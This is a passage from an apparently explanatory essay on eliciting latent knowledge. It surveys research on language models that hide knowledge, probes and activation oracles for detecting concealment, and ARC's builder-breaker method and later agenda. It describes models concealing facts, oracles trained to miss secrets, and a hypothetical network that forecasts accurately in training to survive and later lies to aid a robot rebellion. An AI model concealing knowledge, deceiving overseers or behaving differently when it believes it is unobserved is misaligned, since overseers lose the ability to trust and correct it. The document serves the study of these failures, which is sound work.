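The original model received the same text but had no prior information about the invented preferences, so its 46.1 percent measures how much could be inferred from the text alone. Most of the difference between 46.1 and 96.6 percent should come from knowledge inside the trained model, and many of its reviews named the preference it had exploited. The result is somewhat optimistic, because Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and report the best of two to four ways of asking for the review.

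If the added weights had missed an exploiting response, the model might not have been concealing anything. A model that adds population figures out of habit may not represent why it does so, and would then have no explanation to report. Dietz and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they made their training examples. They had to choose cases where the model had knowingly misbehaved, but they admit that "we do not know what the model was actually thinking".

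### Knowledge inferred from behaviour

Chinese developers train their language models to avoid or misreport politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so these models conceal facts without an experimenter training them to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) inferred from Qwen3 models' occasional correct answers that the models have knowledge their answers usually don't reflect.

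Researchers asked models 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts. Over ten answers to each question, one model stated 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it stated 73 percent. The training data did not contain the facts, so the model must already have had them. The same models were good at judging whether their own answers were false when the researchers presented those answers as another model's.

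When the retrained model stated a fact, that is strong evidence that it knew the fact. The 27 percent of facts that it did not state are much harder to interpret. It may still have been concealing some of them, and it may never have learned others, because the list of facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, and Qwen3 may not have learned everything on it.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to distinguish directly between a model that doesn't know an answer and one that is hiding it. The method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave language models multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as known if the model chose it when it had no reason to hide it. To study concealment, Dingeto used models that had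 been instructed or trained to answer wrongly.

The method first takes questions that the model answers correctly when honest. For each, it subtracts the average activation on the wrong options from the activation on the right one. The average of these differences over all the questions is a direction *w*. For a new question, each option *j* with activation *x*ⱼ gets the score

*r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*,

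and the option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognises". To find concealment, Dingeto compares that option's score with the score of the option the model actually chose. A large difference suggests that the model recognised one answer and gave another.

When eight models followed instructions to hide answers they knew, the method found the right answer 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models could not answer, it found the right answer 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It was harder to tell whether a model was hiding a particular answer or did not know it, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89 in three models whose concealment was trained or built in.

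Dingeto also tried to change one model's choice by adding *w* to its activations at a wrong option. The model then picked that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. This suggests that the model uses *w* to answer, although most attempts failed.

The experimenter finds the direction using questions whose answers they already know. Relying on it to reveal undetectable tampering therefore assumes that it also works when no one can check the answer, and relying on a reporter trained on easy cases requires the same assumption.

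Beliefs inferred from behaviour in one situation may also not carry over to another. The benchmark by Ren and colleagues assumes that a model under pressure still believes the answer it gave to a neutral prompt. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the benchmark's scenarios, in which it plays a guard whom the president asks about a security breach. It replied in the style of a novel, with stage directions. The benchmark would count the guard's false assurance as a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction.

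### Knowledge that the experiment assumes

Harris and colleagues did not test separately for hidden knowledge. In their arithmetic experiment, they assumed that a seven-billion-parameter language model can add one-digit numbers. The assumption is safe, so the three runs that kept agreeing with wrong sums are better seen as failures to elicit the model's knowledge than as evidence that it can't add.

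In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Pairs of answers were balanced 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels. With random labels, the figure was 49.4 percent, so the extra text in the prompts did not cause the improvement.

Before any of this training, the model had scored 82 percent when asked to be unbiased, so it already had the ability, and the labels preserved or restored only part of it. This comparison supports the assumption better than the trained model's score alone, because a low score could also have meant that the model had never learned what a balanced article looks like. But writing balanced articles is a skill, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model will report a fact.

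### What does a failure to elicit knowledge show?

The reliability of the method determines how much a failure shows. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not know a secret word. The auditor's oracle names the word 21 percent of the time if the model knows it and never if it doesn't. If the oracle fails, the probability that the model knows the word is

0.5 × 0.79 / (0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

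The failure lowered the probability only from 50 to 44 percent. A failure by an oracle that succeeded 94 percent of the time would have lowered it to about 6 percent.

The success rate depends heavily on how the auditor uses the oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found them right in 17 to 65 percent of cases. One oracle was right 6 percent of the time when it read activations from halfway through the target model and 41 percent when it read them from three-quarters of the way through, although the model's knowledge was the same in both tests. The oracles also did better when choosing from a list of 20 words than when answering freely, in one case more than twice as well, because in free answers they tended to put probability on general words such as "secret".

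Asking an oracle for its confidence doesn't help. In one example, an oracle gave 100 percent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer. Repeating the question 20 times was more informative, since the right answer came back 75 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution when asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested. It asks the question with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, in case the oracle is biased towards whichever word comes last.

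An oracle can learn to miss what an auditor is looking for. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model identified the hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

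Simple classifiers could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The fault arose in the later layers, where an oracle turns what it has read into an answer. After an oracle failed to name the word, an auditor who assumed a success rate of 94 percent would calculate a 6 percent chance that the model knows it. With the true rate of 35 percent, the chance is 39 percent.

It therefore helps to test a method on a model that has really lost the knowledge. Dingeto did this with *unlearning*, training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. When a model was hiding answers, the method still recognised them. After unlearning, the method's success fell to about its level on questions the model had never been able to answer. An auditor needs this contrast to tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one.

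Even so, a low reading doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A little further training can bring back some of what unlearning seemed to remove, so the model's weights may still hold it in a form that neither prompts nor the detector can reach. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to hide its recognition of the right answer could defeat the test, since it would give the same reading as a model that lacks the knowledge.

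## Why are ambiguous cases of knowledge excluded?

Suppose a perfect predictor models the vault atom by atom and forecasts every sensor reading correctly. Over many years, a machine replaces every carbon atom in the diamond with another carbon atom. If the owner then asks whether the diamond is still there, the right answer is unclear even though the predictor has all the facts, because people have never had to decide whether a diamond with all new atoms is the same diamond.

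Perfect forecasts therefore don't settle whether the predictor's internal state counts as knowing something in human terms. Christiano and colleagues mention this slow replacement as a borderline case of theft. They exclude such cases by limiting themselves to *narrow elicitation*, meaning they seek answers only to questions people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The Alignment Research Center similarly described the goal of its 2022 contest as honest answers to "straightforward" questions.

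### What counts as a failure?

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a case where the system gives a bad answer despite knowing better. Such a case has to meet three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that might clarify the words.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete and easy to grasp, and that the situation is a central example of it.
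- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but says that the event didn't happen.

A thief swapping the diamond for a fake in a few seconds and running off with it is a valid case, but the slow replacement of atoms fails the second condition. The method of theft can be as strange as you like, because people only have to understand the outcome. Even if the thief used undiscovered physics, "the diamond is not in the room" would still be easy to understand and clearly true.

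The loss-based criteria for knowledge spell out the third condition, but people still have to apply them and could dismiss an awkward failure by calling it ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because every method they know of fails in cases that nobody would call ambiguous. The human simulator gives wrong answers to the simplest questions. The researchers would consider it significant progress to find a method whose only failures left people unsure whether it had failed.

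### Do things look normal for the normal reason?

Some borderline cases still matter. For example, an owner would want to know if a machine was replacing the diamond's atoms. Christiano and colleagues handle many of these cases by asking why things look the way they do, which doesn't require an exact definition of "the same diamond".

Someone who sees the diamond on camera assumes a simple explanation, that the diamond has been sitting on the pedestal, nothing has happened to it, and the camera has recorded it. But other histories would produce the same footage. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture. If the footage shows happy people, they may be actors, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. The reporter has to distinguish the simple explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to identify which of the others is true. Even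 "it happened by chance" would be acceptable, as long as the reporter didn't endorse the simple explanation.

Christiano and colleagues point out that each alternative breaks the usual connection between cause and appearance. A moving picture could show almost anything, so if it shows an undisturbed room, someone must have worked to make it show that.

They illustrate the test with an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair. At 7:06, a man asks whether he is looking at the chair he sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the answer should be yes, because the chair's persistence explains, in his terms, why it looks the same. If someone swapped it for a carefully chosen copy at 7:05, it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would be just as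 false if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even though people might argue about whether it was still the same chair. The same reasoning applies to the diamond with new atoms.

In a second case, people believe that *miasma*, or bad air, causes influenza, while their AI system knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people know of no other explanation for such a cluster. Christiano and colleagues would want the system to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people describe with that word. If someone had poisoned the guests, the system should say that miasma was not the cause, even though people might infer it from the same evidence. Saying that miasma was present leaves people with a false theory of disease, but narrow elicitation doesn't require the system to correct it. Christiano and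 colleagues would not accept any case about miasma as a counterexample, because the concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

For the strawberry, the test has to go further back in time. Suppose people ask an AI system to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer. But an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. One can trace this history back to an unambiguous strawberry plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. A strawberry assembled from atoms fails the test at the first step, because it didn't come from a plant. If the system had instead built a plant with the right DNA and picked the fruit from it, the test would fail one step further back, because the plant didn't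 grow from a seed.

The test detects interference only where it contradicts an explanation that people already have. If Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, he might say 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people had no better explanation of the choice to begin with. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, people would explain Bob's answer by saying that he learned it and is reporting it. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and makes him say "Paris", that explanation is unambiguously wrong.

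### Could narrow answers be enough for safety?

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that AI systems could protect people without resolving ambiguous cases. If the systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. In a future that is going well, it should be clear whether people are safe. If it is unclear whether they are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and the system can reject that future without resolving the ambiguity.

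*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sketches how the reporter might guide a powerful system. A person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of themselves 24 hours from now. One version has eaten, for example, and another has missed a meal because of something the system did. The person chooses the version they would most trust with the next decision. The system predicts whom that version would choose, and so on through a long series of delegates. It then takes the action the last delegate would like best. Each choice needs only simple facts about the near future, but the last delegate may have become wise enough to judge the distant future.

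The scheme assumes that people reason sensibly about their own situation, and that an AI system can keep them safe while it competes for resources on their behalf. Small errors might also add up over the series. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow. They use the scheme to illustrate why narrow answers might be enough, and leave many details open.

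The most serious gap left by excluding ambiguous cases is subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement for one particular viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. The viewer has been safe and well fed throughout, and nothing in their deliberation looks wrong. A narrow reporter could answer every question truthfully without revealing the manipulation, because it cannot distinguish random influences from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

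Christiano and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Suppose the viewer might have seen any one of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them beforehand. Only one of them would change the viewer's belief that a future full of paperclips is bad. If the system averages the judgments of all 1,000 possible viewers, the one who was persuaded hardly affects the result.

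Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people stay sane in the air they evolved to breathe, but most slightly different atmospheres would gradually drive them mad. The average would then favour the conclusions of the mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions to which people are adapted. The system would also have to report what would have happened if other agents had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

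There is a case for starting with narrow questions whether or not these repairs work, because a method that can't reveal a simple theft is unlikely to reveal a manipulation that nobody would recognise.

### Why does ontology mismatch remain in the problem?

In an ambiguous case, even complete knowledge of what happened would not settle the answer. In an ontology mismatch, the question has a clear answer, but the predictor represents what happened in concepts that people don't use. Either can occur without the other. If a thief swaps the diamond in seconds and the predictor tracks only atoms, there is a mismatch but no ambiguity. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms over many years and the predictor has a variable for the diamond, there may be ambiguity without a mismatch.

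Christiano and colleagues exclude ambiguous cases but keep the mismatch between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of their work, describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. Earlier work on this mapping often emphasised borderline cases. Research on "model splintering", for instance, starts with a partial translation that already handles the narrow questions and studies how to extend it. Christiano and colleagues call extending the translation the other half of the problem and set it aside.

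In the standard example of a mismatch, people think of rigid objects and flowing liquids, while the AI system models the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues use such examples because they are simple, but they don't expect this kind of mismatch and think it would be relatively easy to translate. A system might also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it could forecast the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Such a system should still be good at predicting what individuals say, so its reporter might learn to repeat what people would say instead of translating.

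They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the system's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. They point to large language models as an existing example, because the models' internal computation contains some structures that researchers recognise and much that they don't.

People may not be able to avoid the mismatch by adopting the AI system's model as their own. *Imitative generalization*, a proposed training method, searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers. It may also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which is worse if nobody notices. In either case, people would have an excellent model of the video but could not use it to find out about the diamond.

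Christiano and colleagues are still hopeful. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program and a way to watch ourselves in it. Discovering the program's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the finished program might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone had found it. They want to explain how people would recognise the right match in any model, but so far they can't.

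### Does the problem already assume shared concepts?

The problem allows the predictor's concepts to be arbitrarily alien, which seems to conflict with the assumption that it knows about the diamond. If knowing about the diamond helps it to predict, "diamond" must pick out something useful in its model as well as in ours. One could therefore object that the problem assumes from the start that people and the predictor share some concepts.

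In a strong version of the objection, the diamond is an unusually simple concept for both people and the predictor, and it is useful to both for roughly the same reasons. There is only one diamond in the vault, and it would be odd to call the two concepts the same if they served entirely different purposes. On this view, the problem has no solution without this overlap, because people would see no natural difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, and could define the translator only if they already knew everything the predictor knows.

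This is close to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world lends itself to certain concepts, such as "tree", that people and AI systems will both find useful. The hypothesis is controversial. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth, its best-known proponent, guesses that Yudkowsky rejects it and expects AI systems to use fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. Its theory is also at an early stage. The 2025 update to *The Plan*, a report on this research, describes the mathematical idea of "natural latents" as arguably the only rigorous starting point on the subject.

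Christiano and colleagues have their strongest replies to the claim about simplicity. By their criteria for knowledge, the feature of the computation that tracks the diamond's location could be a very complicated function of billions of variables. In the Game of Life example, the predictor could model only cells and still determine whether a block was present. If the diamond were always a simple concept in the predictor's terms, a penalty for complexity would have a good chance of finding the direct translator. Assuming simplicity would therefore make the problem easier, and knowledge of the diamond doesn't imply it.

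If anything, assuming perfect prediction makes simplicity less likely. With enough computing power, the best way to forecast might be to simulate every molecule of air, which doesn't require a concept as coarse as "diamond". Human concepts may be most useful to systems of intermediate ability, and nobody knows whether the dangerous systems will be in that range.

The claim about shared reasons is also doubtful. One person might follow a footballer with a tracking device, which works because people move continuously. Another might work out where he is from match schedules and gossip. Both can know where he is, although their methods have little in common. However, the objection is right that many proposed solutions need more overlap than this. For instance, penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation helps only if the predictor works through events in roughly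 the order people think of them.

The predictor almost certainly represents the human concept of the diamond in some form because, by the first condition for a valid counterexample, it can predict how people use the word "diamond". But that representation may be part of its model of people, which the human simulator uses. A direct translator has to connect the word to the predictor's model of the vault.

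Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what this connection is, or even why one should expect it to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because they correspond to the same reality, so one could translate from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human model. Abram Demski, in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), treats the whole problem as this question of what gives a belief its meaning. He compares beliefs to a map, which needs a scale and a key to relate it to the land. In this comparison, perfect forecasts are evidence that the predictor has a good map, but they don't show how to read it.

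A weaker form of the objection therefore succeeds, because the problem does assume some overlap between the learned model and the human model. Christiano and colleagues include this in their definition of the mismatch they study, where the learned model "corresponds in some way to the human model". If nothing in the predictor corresponded to the diamond's location, a wrong answer wouldn't count against a training method, as with the lazy predictor.

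The claim that the problem would otherwise be unsolvable matters most when a correspondence exists but people could never recognise it. Training might still produce the direct translator in that case, for instance if reusing the predictor's conclusions took less computation than imitating a person. But people couldn't check the translation themselves, so they would need some other reason to believe that training had produced the direct translator.

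## Is it good method to assume a perfect predictor?

It is reasonable to assume a perfect predictor when trying to refute a training method, because a method that fails with a perfect predictor doesn't work in every case. The assumption isn't enough to show that a method works, since real predictors make mistakes.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a *builder*, who proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker*, who looks for ways they could fail. One round goes like this:

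1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as correcting the reporter's answers about nights that people fully understand.
2. The breaker describes a possible world to test it in, such as one where the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder names the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead, here the human simulator.
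5. The builder can argue that this story is implausible, and can ask for more details in the hope of finding a contradiction.

The builder needs a new strategy if the breaker's story holds up; otherwise, the breaker needs a new story. Christiano and colleagues hope to find either a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or a case that defeats every strategy they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem can be solved.

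The breaker's world has to be consistent and physically possible, but it doesn't have to be likely, so the breaker can use a very good predictor as a test case. This is useful because if the reporter gives a false answer when the predictor had the right information, the builder can't blame the predictor's ignorance. A perfect predictor might not be physically possible, since it would have to decode any encrypted message, but the breaker rarely needs one. To defeat a strategy that produces the human simulator, the breaker only has to describe one theft that the predictor gets right and that a person watching the video would miss.

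Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because they fear a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The game is also fast, because they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

Christiano and colleagues are similarly generous to *debate* and *iterated amplification*, two proposals for training AI assistants on tasks that people can break down into parts small enough to check. They assume that the many possible problems with both proposals have solutions, so that the assistants do science as well as they can and report the results honestly. Even then, the predictor may have latent knowledge that the assistants could not discover with similar resources. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to these proposals, and thinks the most severe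 are those that remain in this optimistic case.

### Does success carry over to a messy predictor?

A worst-case solution has to work with every predictor that training might produce, so showing that it works with perfect predictors is not enough. Suppose the builder trains the reporter on the predictor's forecasts of what an inspector will find the next morning. If the inspectors are reliable and nobody interferes with them, a perfect predictor supplies good labels, but a flawed one would train the reporter to repeat its mistakes.

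A failure in the game can also be less serious than it looks, because a strategy that fails with one contrived predictor might work with every predictor that anyone builds. Some people expect, for example, that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. The worst-case argument shows only that this expectation could be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would be messier than a Bayes net and might mix rules of thumb, logical deduction and different models for different situations. They don't think this would make it easier to train an honest reporter, and write that "if anything we think it would be harder".

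They do think messiness could delay a method's failure. In what they call a caricature, a method works for any predictor whose Bayes net has fewer than a billion parameters. A messy predictor might need a trillion parameters before the method failed, because most of them would not belong to one unified model. That thousandfold difference could matter a great deal in practice, but the method still wouldn't be a worst-case solution.

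The strategies that fail in the game may still be useful together. If Christiano and colleagues had to make a powerful AI system safe at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training but fails later has probably failed by answering as a person would. When the reporters disagree, the one with the alarming answer is therefore more likely to be right. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different.

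### What if the predictor learns or pursues goals?

Assuming perfect forecasts leaves open how the predictor makes them. Training could produce a predictor that itself runs a search or a learning process, which Christiano and colleagues call *learned optimization*.

Suppose the predictor works out which objects are in the vault, then trains a small model to simulate them quickly. This inner model may contain knowledge that is nowhere else in the predictor. To report that knowledge, the reporter would have to solve a small version of the original problem, perhaps a new one each night. A reporter trained only to give answers that people approve of might instead train an inner reporter to say what a person would say. Christiano and colleagues call this the "meta-human-simulator".

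In another of their cases, the predictor has an inner model and uses it to choose the calculations it expects to give a low loss, as a person might decide what to work out on paper. If such a system also answers questions, it may recognise inputs that could never have appeared in training. Training would then not have shaped its answers to those inputs, and they could be badly wrong.

Christiano and colleagues have three tentative ideas for such cases. People could try to find the inner model and apply the same elicitation method to it. They could ask the system for evidence that an answer came from a good procedure, such as the fastest one that answers a wide range of questions well. Finally, a good enough elicitation method might work on the inner model unchanged, though they doubt this.

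"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concentrates on translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones, which it says could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent of the remaining difficulty. It takes a "fairly skeptical" view of research that assumes a solution to either translation or learned optimization in order to study the other, because it has no precise way to separate the two and important difficulties could fall between them. It still starts with translation, since a method for inner models will probably have to build on a method for simpler ones.

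This scepticism also counts against assuming a perfect predictor too early. In the Alignment Research Center's follow-up post of November 2022, a network that learns to predict videos has the goal of increasing the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training as a way to survive, then later gives deliberately false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. Such a network could have a perfect record in training, but it is not a perfect predictor, because its forecasts are wrong when it matters most. Assuming a perfect predictor therefore means assuming that the network is not like this one.

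### What if a forecast changes what it forecasts?

So far, the right probability has not depended on the forecast, but it can if people react to the forecast. Suppose the owner hires guards whenever the predicted chance of a burglary is above 50 percent, and the true chance is 10 percent with guards and 80 percent without them. Then any forecast above 50 percent makes the true chance 10 percent, and any other forecast makes it 80 percent. No forecast is correct, so a perfect predictor is impossible here.

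A more gradual reaction can solve this. If the true chance falls steadily from 80 to 10 percent as the forecast *p* rises from 0 to 1, a correct forecast must satisfy

*p* = 0.8 − 0.7*p*,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.47.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose thieves read the forecast and come only if it gives at least an even chance that the vault's outer door will open. The door opens with probability 0.99 if they come and 0.3 if they stay away. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 would then each be correct if announced, but the average log loss is 0.611 nats for the first and 0.056 for the second. Training that took into account the forecast's effect on the thieves would favour 0.99, the forecast that brings them.

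A perfect predictor can choose between forecasts only when more than one would be correct. If it has goals, it could then choose the forecast that suits them and still be perfect. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the predictor never shapes early outputs to make later predictions easier, but this doesn't determine which forecast it chooses, because each is the best possible one if the predictor makes it.

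The SmartVault mostly avoids this difficulty. Its forecasts influence which plan the search chooses, but each one concerns what will happen *if* the vault carries out a given plan, so it can be correct whether or not the vault chooses that plan. The difficulty returns if a forecast affects the night in some other way, for instance because a burglar gets hold of it. People could instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but if somebody saw every forecast in training, this question has the same weakness as asking about a microphone that nobody installed.

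### Can people use a predictor without reading its knowledge?

Hubinger and colleagues look for safe uses of a predictor that don't require access to its latent knowledge. They agree that choosing plans by their predicted results, as the SmartVault does, would probably require such access. But people could also use a predictor to obtain useful work. For example, they could give it a description of a researcher starting a project and have it predict what a camera pointed at the researcher's desk would show a year later. The predictor would have to model what the researcher would do during that year, and people could read the resulting work in the prediction.

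Hubinger and colleagues think that large language models may be predictors of this kind. The counterpart of the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and then to training data. The model treats a prompt as evidence that certain words appeared, and infers what kind of world would have produced them. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday.

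People can ask the predictor to suppose only what it could observe. They can ask it to suppose that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is in the vault. Hubinger and colleagues call a supposition about what the predictor observes an *observation conditional*.

The main risk they identify is that the predictor may predict the output of another AI system, perhaps without people realising it. If that system is malicious, an accurate prediction of its writing could be dangerous too. They compare this to a human trying their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence. One probably shouldn't trust that person's output either, even though they aren't superintelligent.

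Asking for better work can increase this risk. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that, a year from now, an AI system will be doing the researcher's work. The AI system would solve a certain hard problem with probability 0.5, and the researcher alone would solve it with probability 0.01. If people ask for a paper that solves the problem, the probability that an AI system wrote it is

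0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

For an easier problem that the researcher would solve with probability 0.4, the figure is only about 12 percent. Perfect accuracy makes the imitation of the AI system more faithful, but it doesn't help because these probabilities are already correct.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by choosing the conditions carefully, so that the model predicts people rather than malicious AI systems. But a human name on a paper is only an observation, and so is the web address of a news article, which someone could fake. Whether a person wrote the paper is a latent variable, like the diamond's location. The approach therefore depends on finding observations that make a human author very likely.

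They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models and similar systems. One reason is that prediction is a simple objective, so they think training is more likely to instil it than other goals. This argument is strongest for models trained only to predict, and in 2023 they were already unsure how well it applied to models further trained on human feedback. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center describes current AI systems as "obsessively focused on their short-term goal". If that is right, many of today's systems are not simply predictors, and choosing the right conditions may not be enough to make them safe.

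### How did the forecasts of 2021 turn out?

In December 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that eliciting latent knowledge has a worst-case solution. He gave a 25 percent chance that major progress would change the picture within a year. He and his colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. They weren't sure that there was any fundamental difficulty, rather than a series of technical problems with particular approaches.

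Five years later, the first forecast is still unresolved. Nobody has found a worst-case solution or shown that none exists. The impossibility theorem of 2026 covers only strategies that might return any agent with a perfect training record.

The second forecast is harder to judge, because the Alignment Research Center did have a new approach within the year, called mechanistic anomaly detection. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Center writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". That makes it difficult to count as the major progress Christiano had in mind. A lack of such progress would be consistent with the forecast, which gave that outcome a 75 percent chance.

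### What did the Alignment Research Center do next?

The 2022 approach tries to do without a translation. Researchers start with nights on which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. The network's predictions for these nights follow a very specific pattern, with several cameras showing the same stone from different angles and the stone hardly changing over time. The researchers then look for an explanation of how the network's computation produces this pattern. The explanation might be, for example, that the network models light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

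One method is to check, on each new night, whether the usual explanation of the picture still accounts for the predicted one. Suppose the usual explanation is that the diamond's atoms stayed where they were, and a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies. Noticing this doesn't require finding the concept "diamond" in the predictor's model.

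The Alignment Research Center began with a system that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show, but the method needs only reasonable predictions on the nights without tampering. It also requires people to be sure that there was no tampering on those nights, and an exact definition of an explanation, which the Center didn't have.

David Matolcsi worked on this programme from October 2023 to January 2025 and came to doubt that it would succeed. The Alignment Research Center itself recommends the critical posts he wrote after leaving. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he argues that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. Anyone explaining a network therefore has to take some facts as given. But if they also take it as given that the model behaves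 well whenever people ask it to, they will miss a model that is only pretending.

Matolcsi also objects that the explanation for the diamond on the vault's cameras might be that a very competent AI system has the goal of making them show a diamond. This explanation holds whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture. Yet some explanations of this kind seem unavoidable in a world full of people and AI systems with goals. For example, a shopper expects to find food in a shop because the staff are there to stock the shelves, without knowing how the food gets there.

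In 2026, a researcher who had returned to the Center wrote under Matolcsi's post that the Center now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept as given only facts about data from outside. It also prefers those facts to be simple. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should not accept it as given. The researcher agreed with Matolcsi that an AI system that builds another may not know whether the new one can be trusted, and that the Center's methods don't guarantee that it can. So the earlier case, in which a plan puts a new AI in charge of the vault, remains unresolved.

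The Center's main work has since moved further from the vault problem, and it now tries to estimate how a network behaves by analysing its weights, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. The researcher from the Center illustrates the difference with a problem about whole numbers. A number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average value for the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

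Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the 2³⁰ numbers and finds that 520 are +1 and 480 are −1. Ordinary sampling gives an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the other numbers are like these. If we instead assume that each unchecked number is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the checked ones were, the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the values follow some hidden pattern. The Center hopes that any such pattern has an explanation, which one can add to the estimate.

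The same caution applies to the reporter, because its answers in cases people can check don't show how it will answer in cases they can't.

The Alignment Research Center's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any type of network there is a way of analysing the weights that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The Center has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random inputs, and has launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks.

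The plan for a trained network is to record each new piece of structure as it appears during training. An estimator would use this record to predict how often the network will cause a catastrophe, and further training would reduce that estimate. If the network learns a scientific fact that people don't know, the record should contain that fact too. This keeps part of the original aim, since the check on the network would have access to everything the network has learned. Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan and is "mostly on the back burner".

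This work starts with the network that training produced, including its mistakes, and no longer assumes an accurate predictor. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain why a model predicts well in training, then use that explanation to work out when its accuracy will get worse. Accuracy could get worse, for instance, because the model outputs its best prediction only when it classifies its situation as training. The plan therefore estimates accuracy in new situations instead of assuming it.

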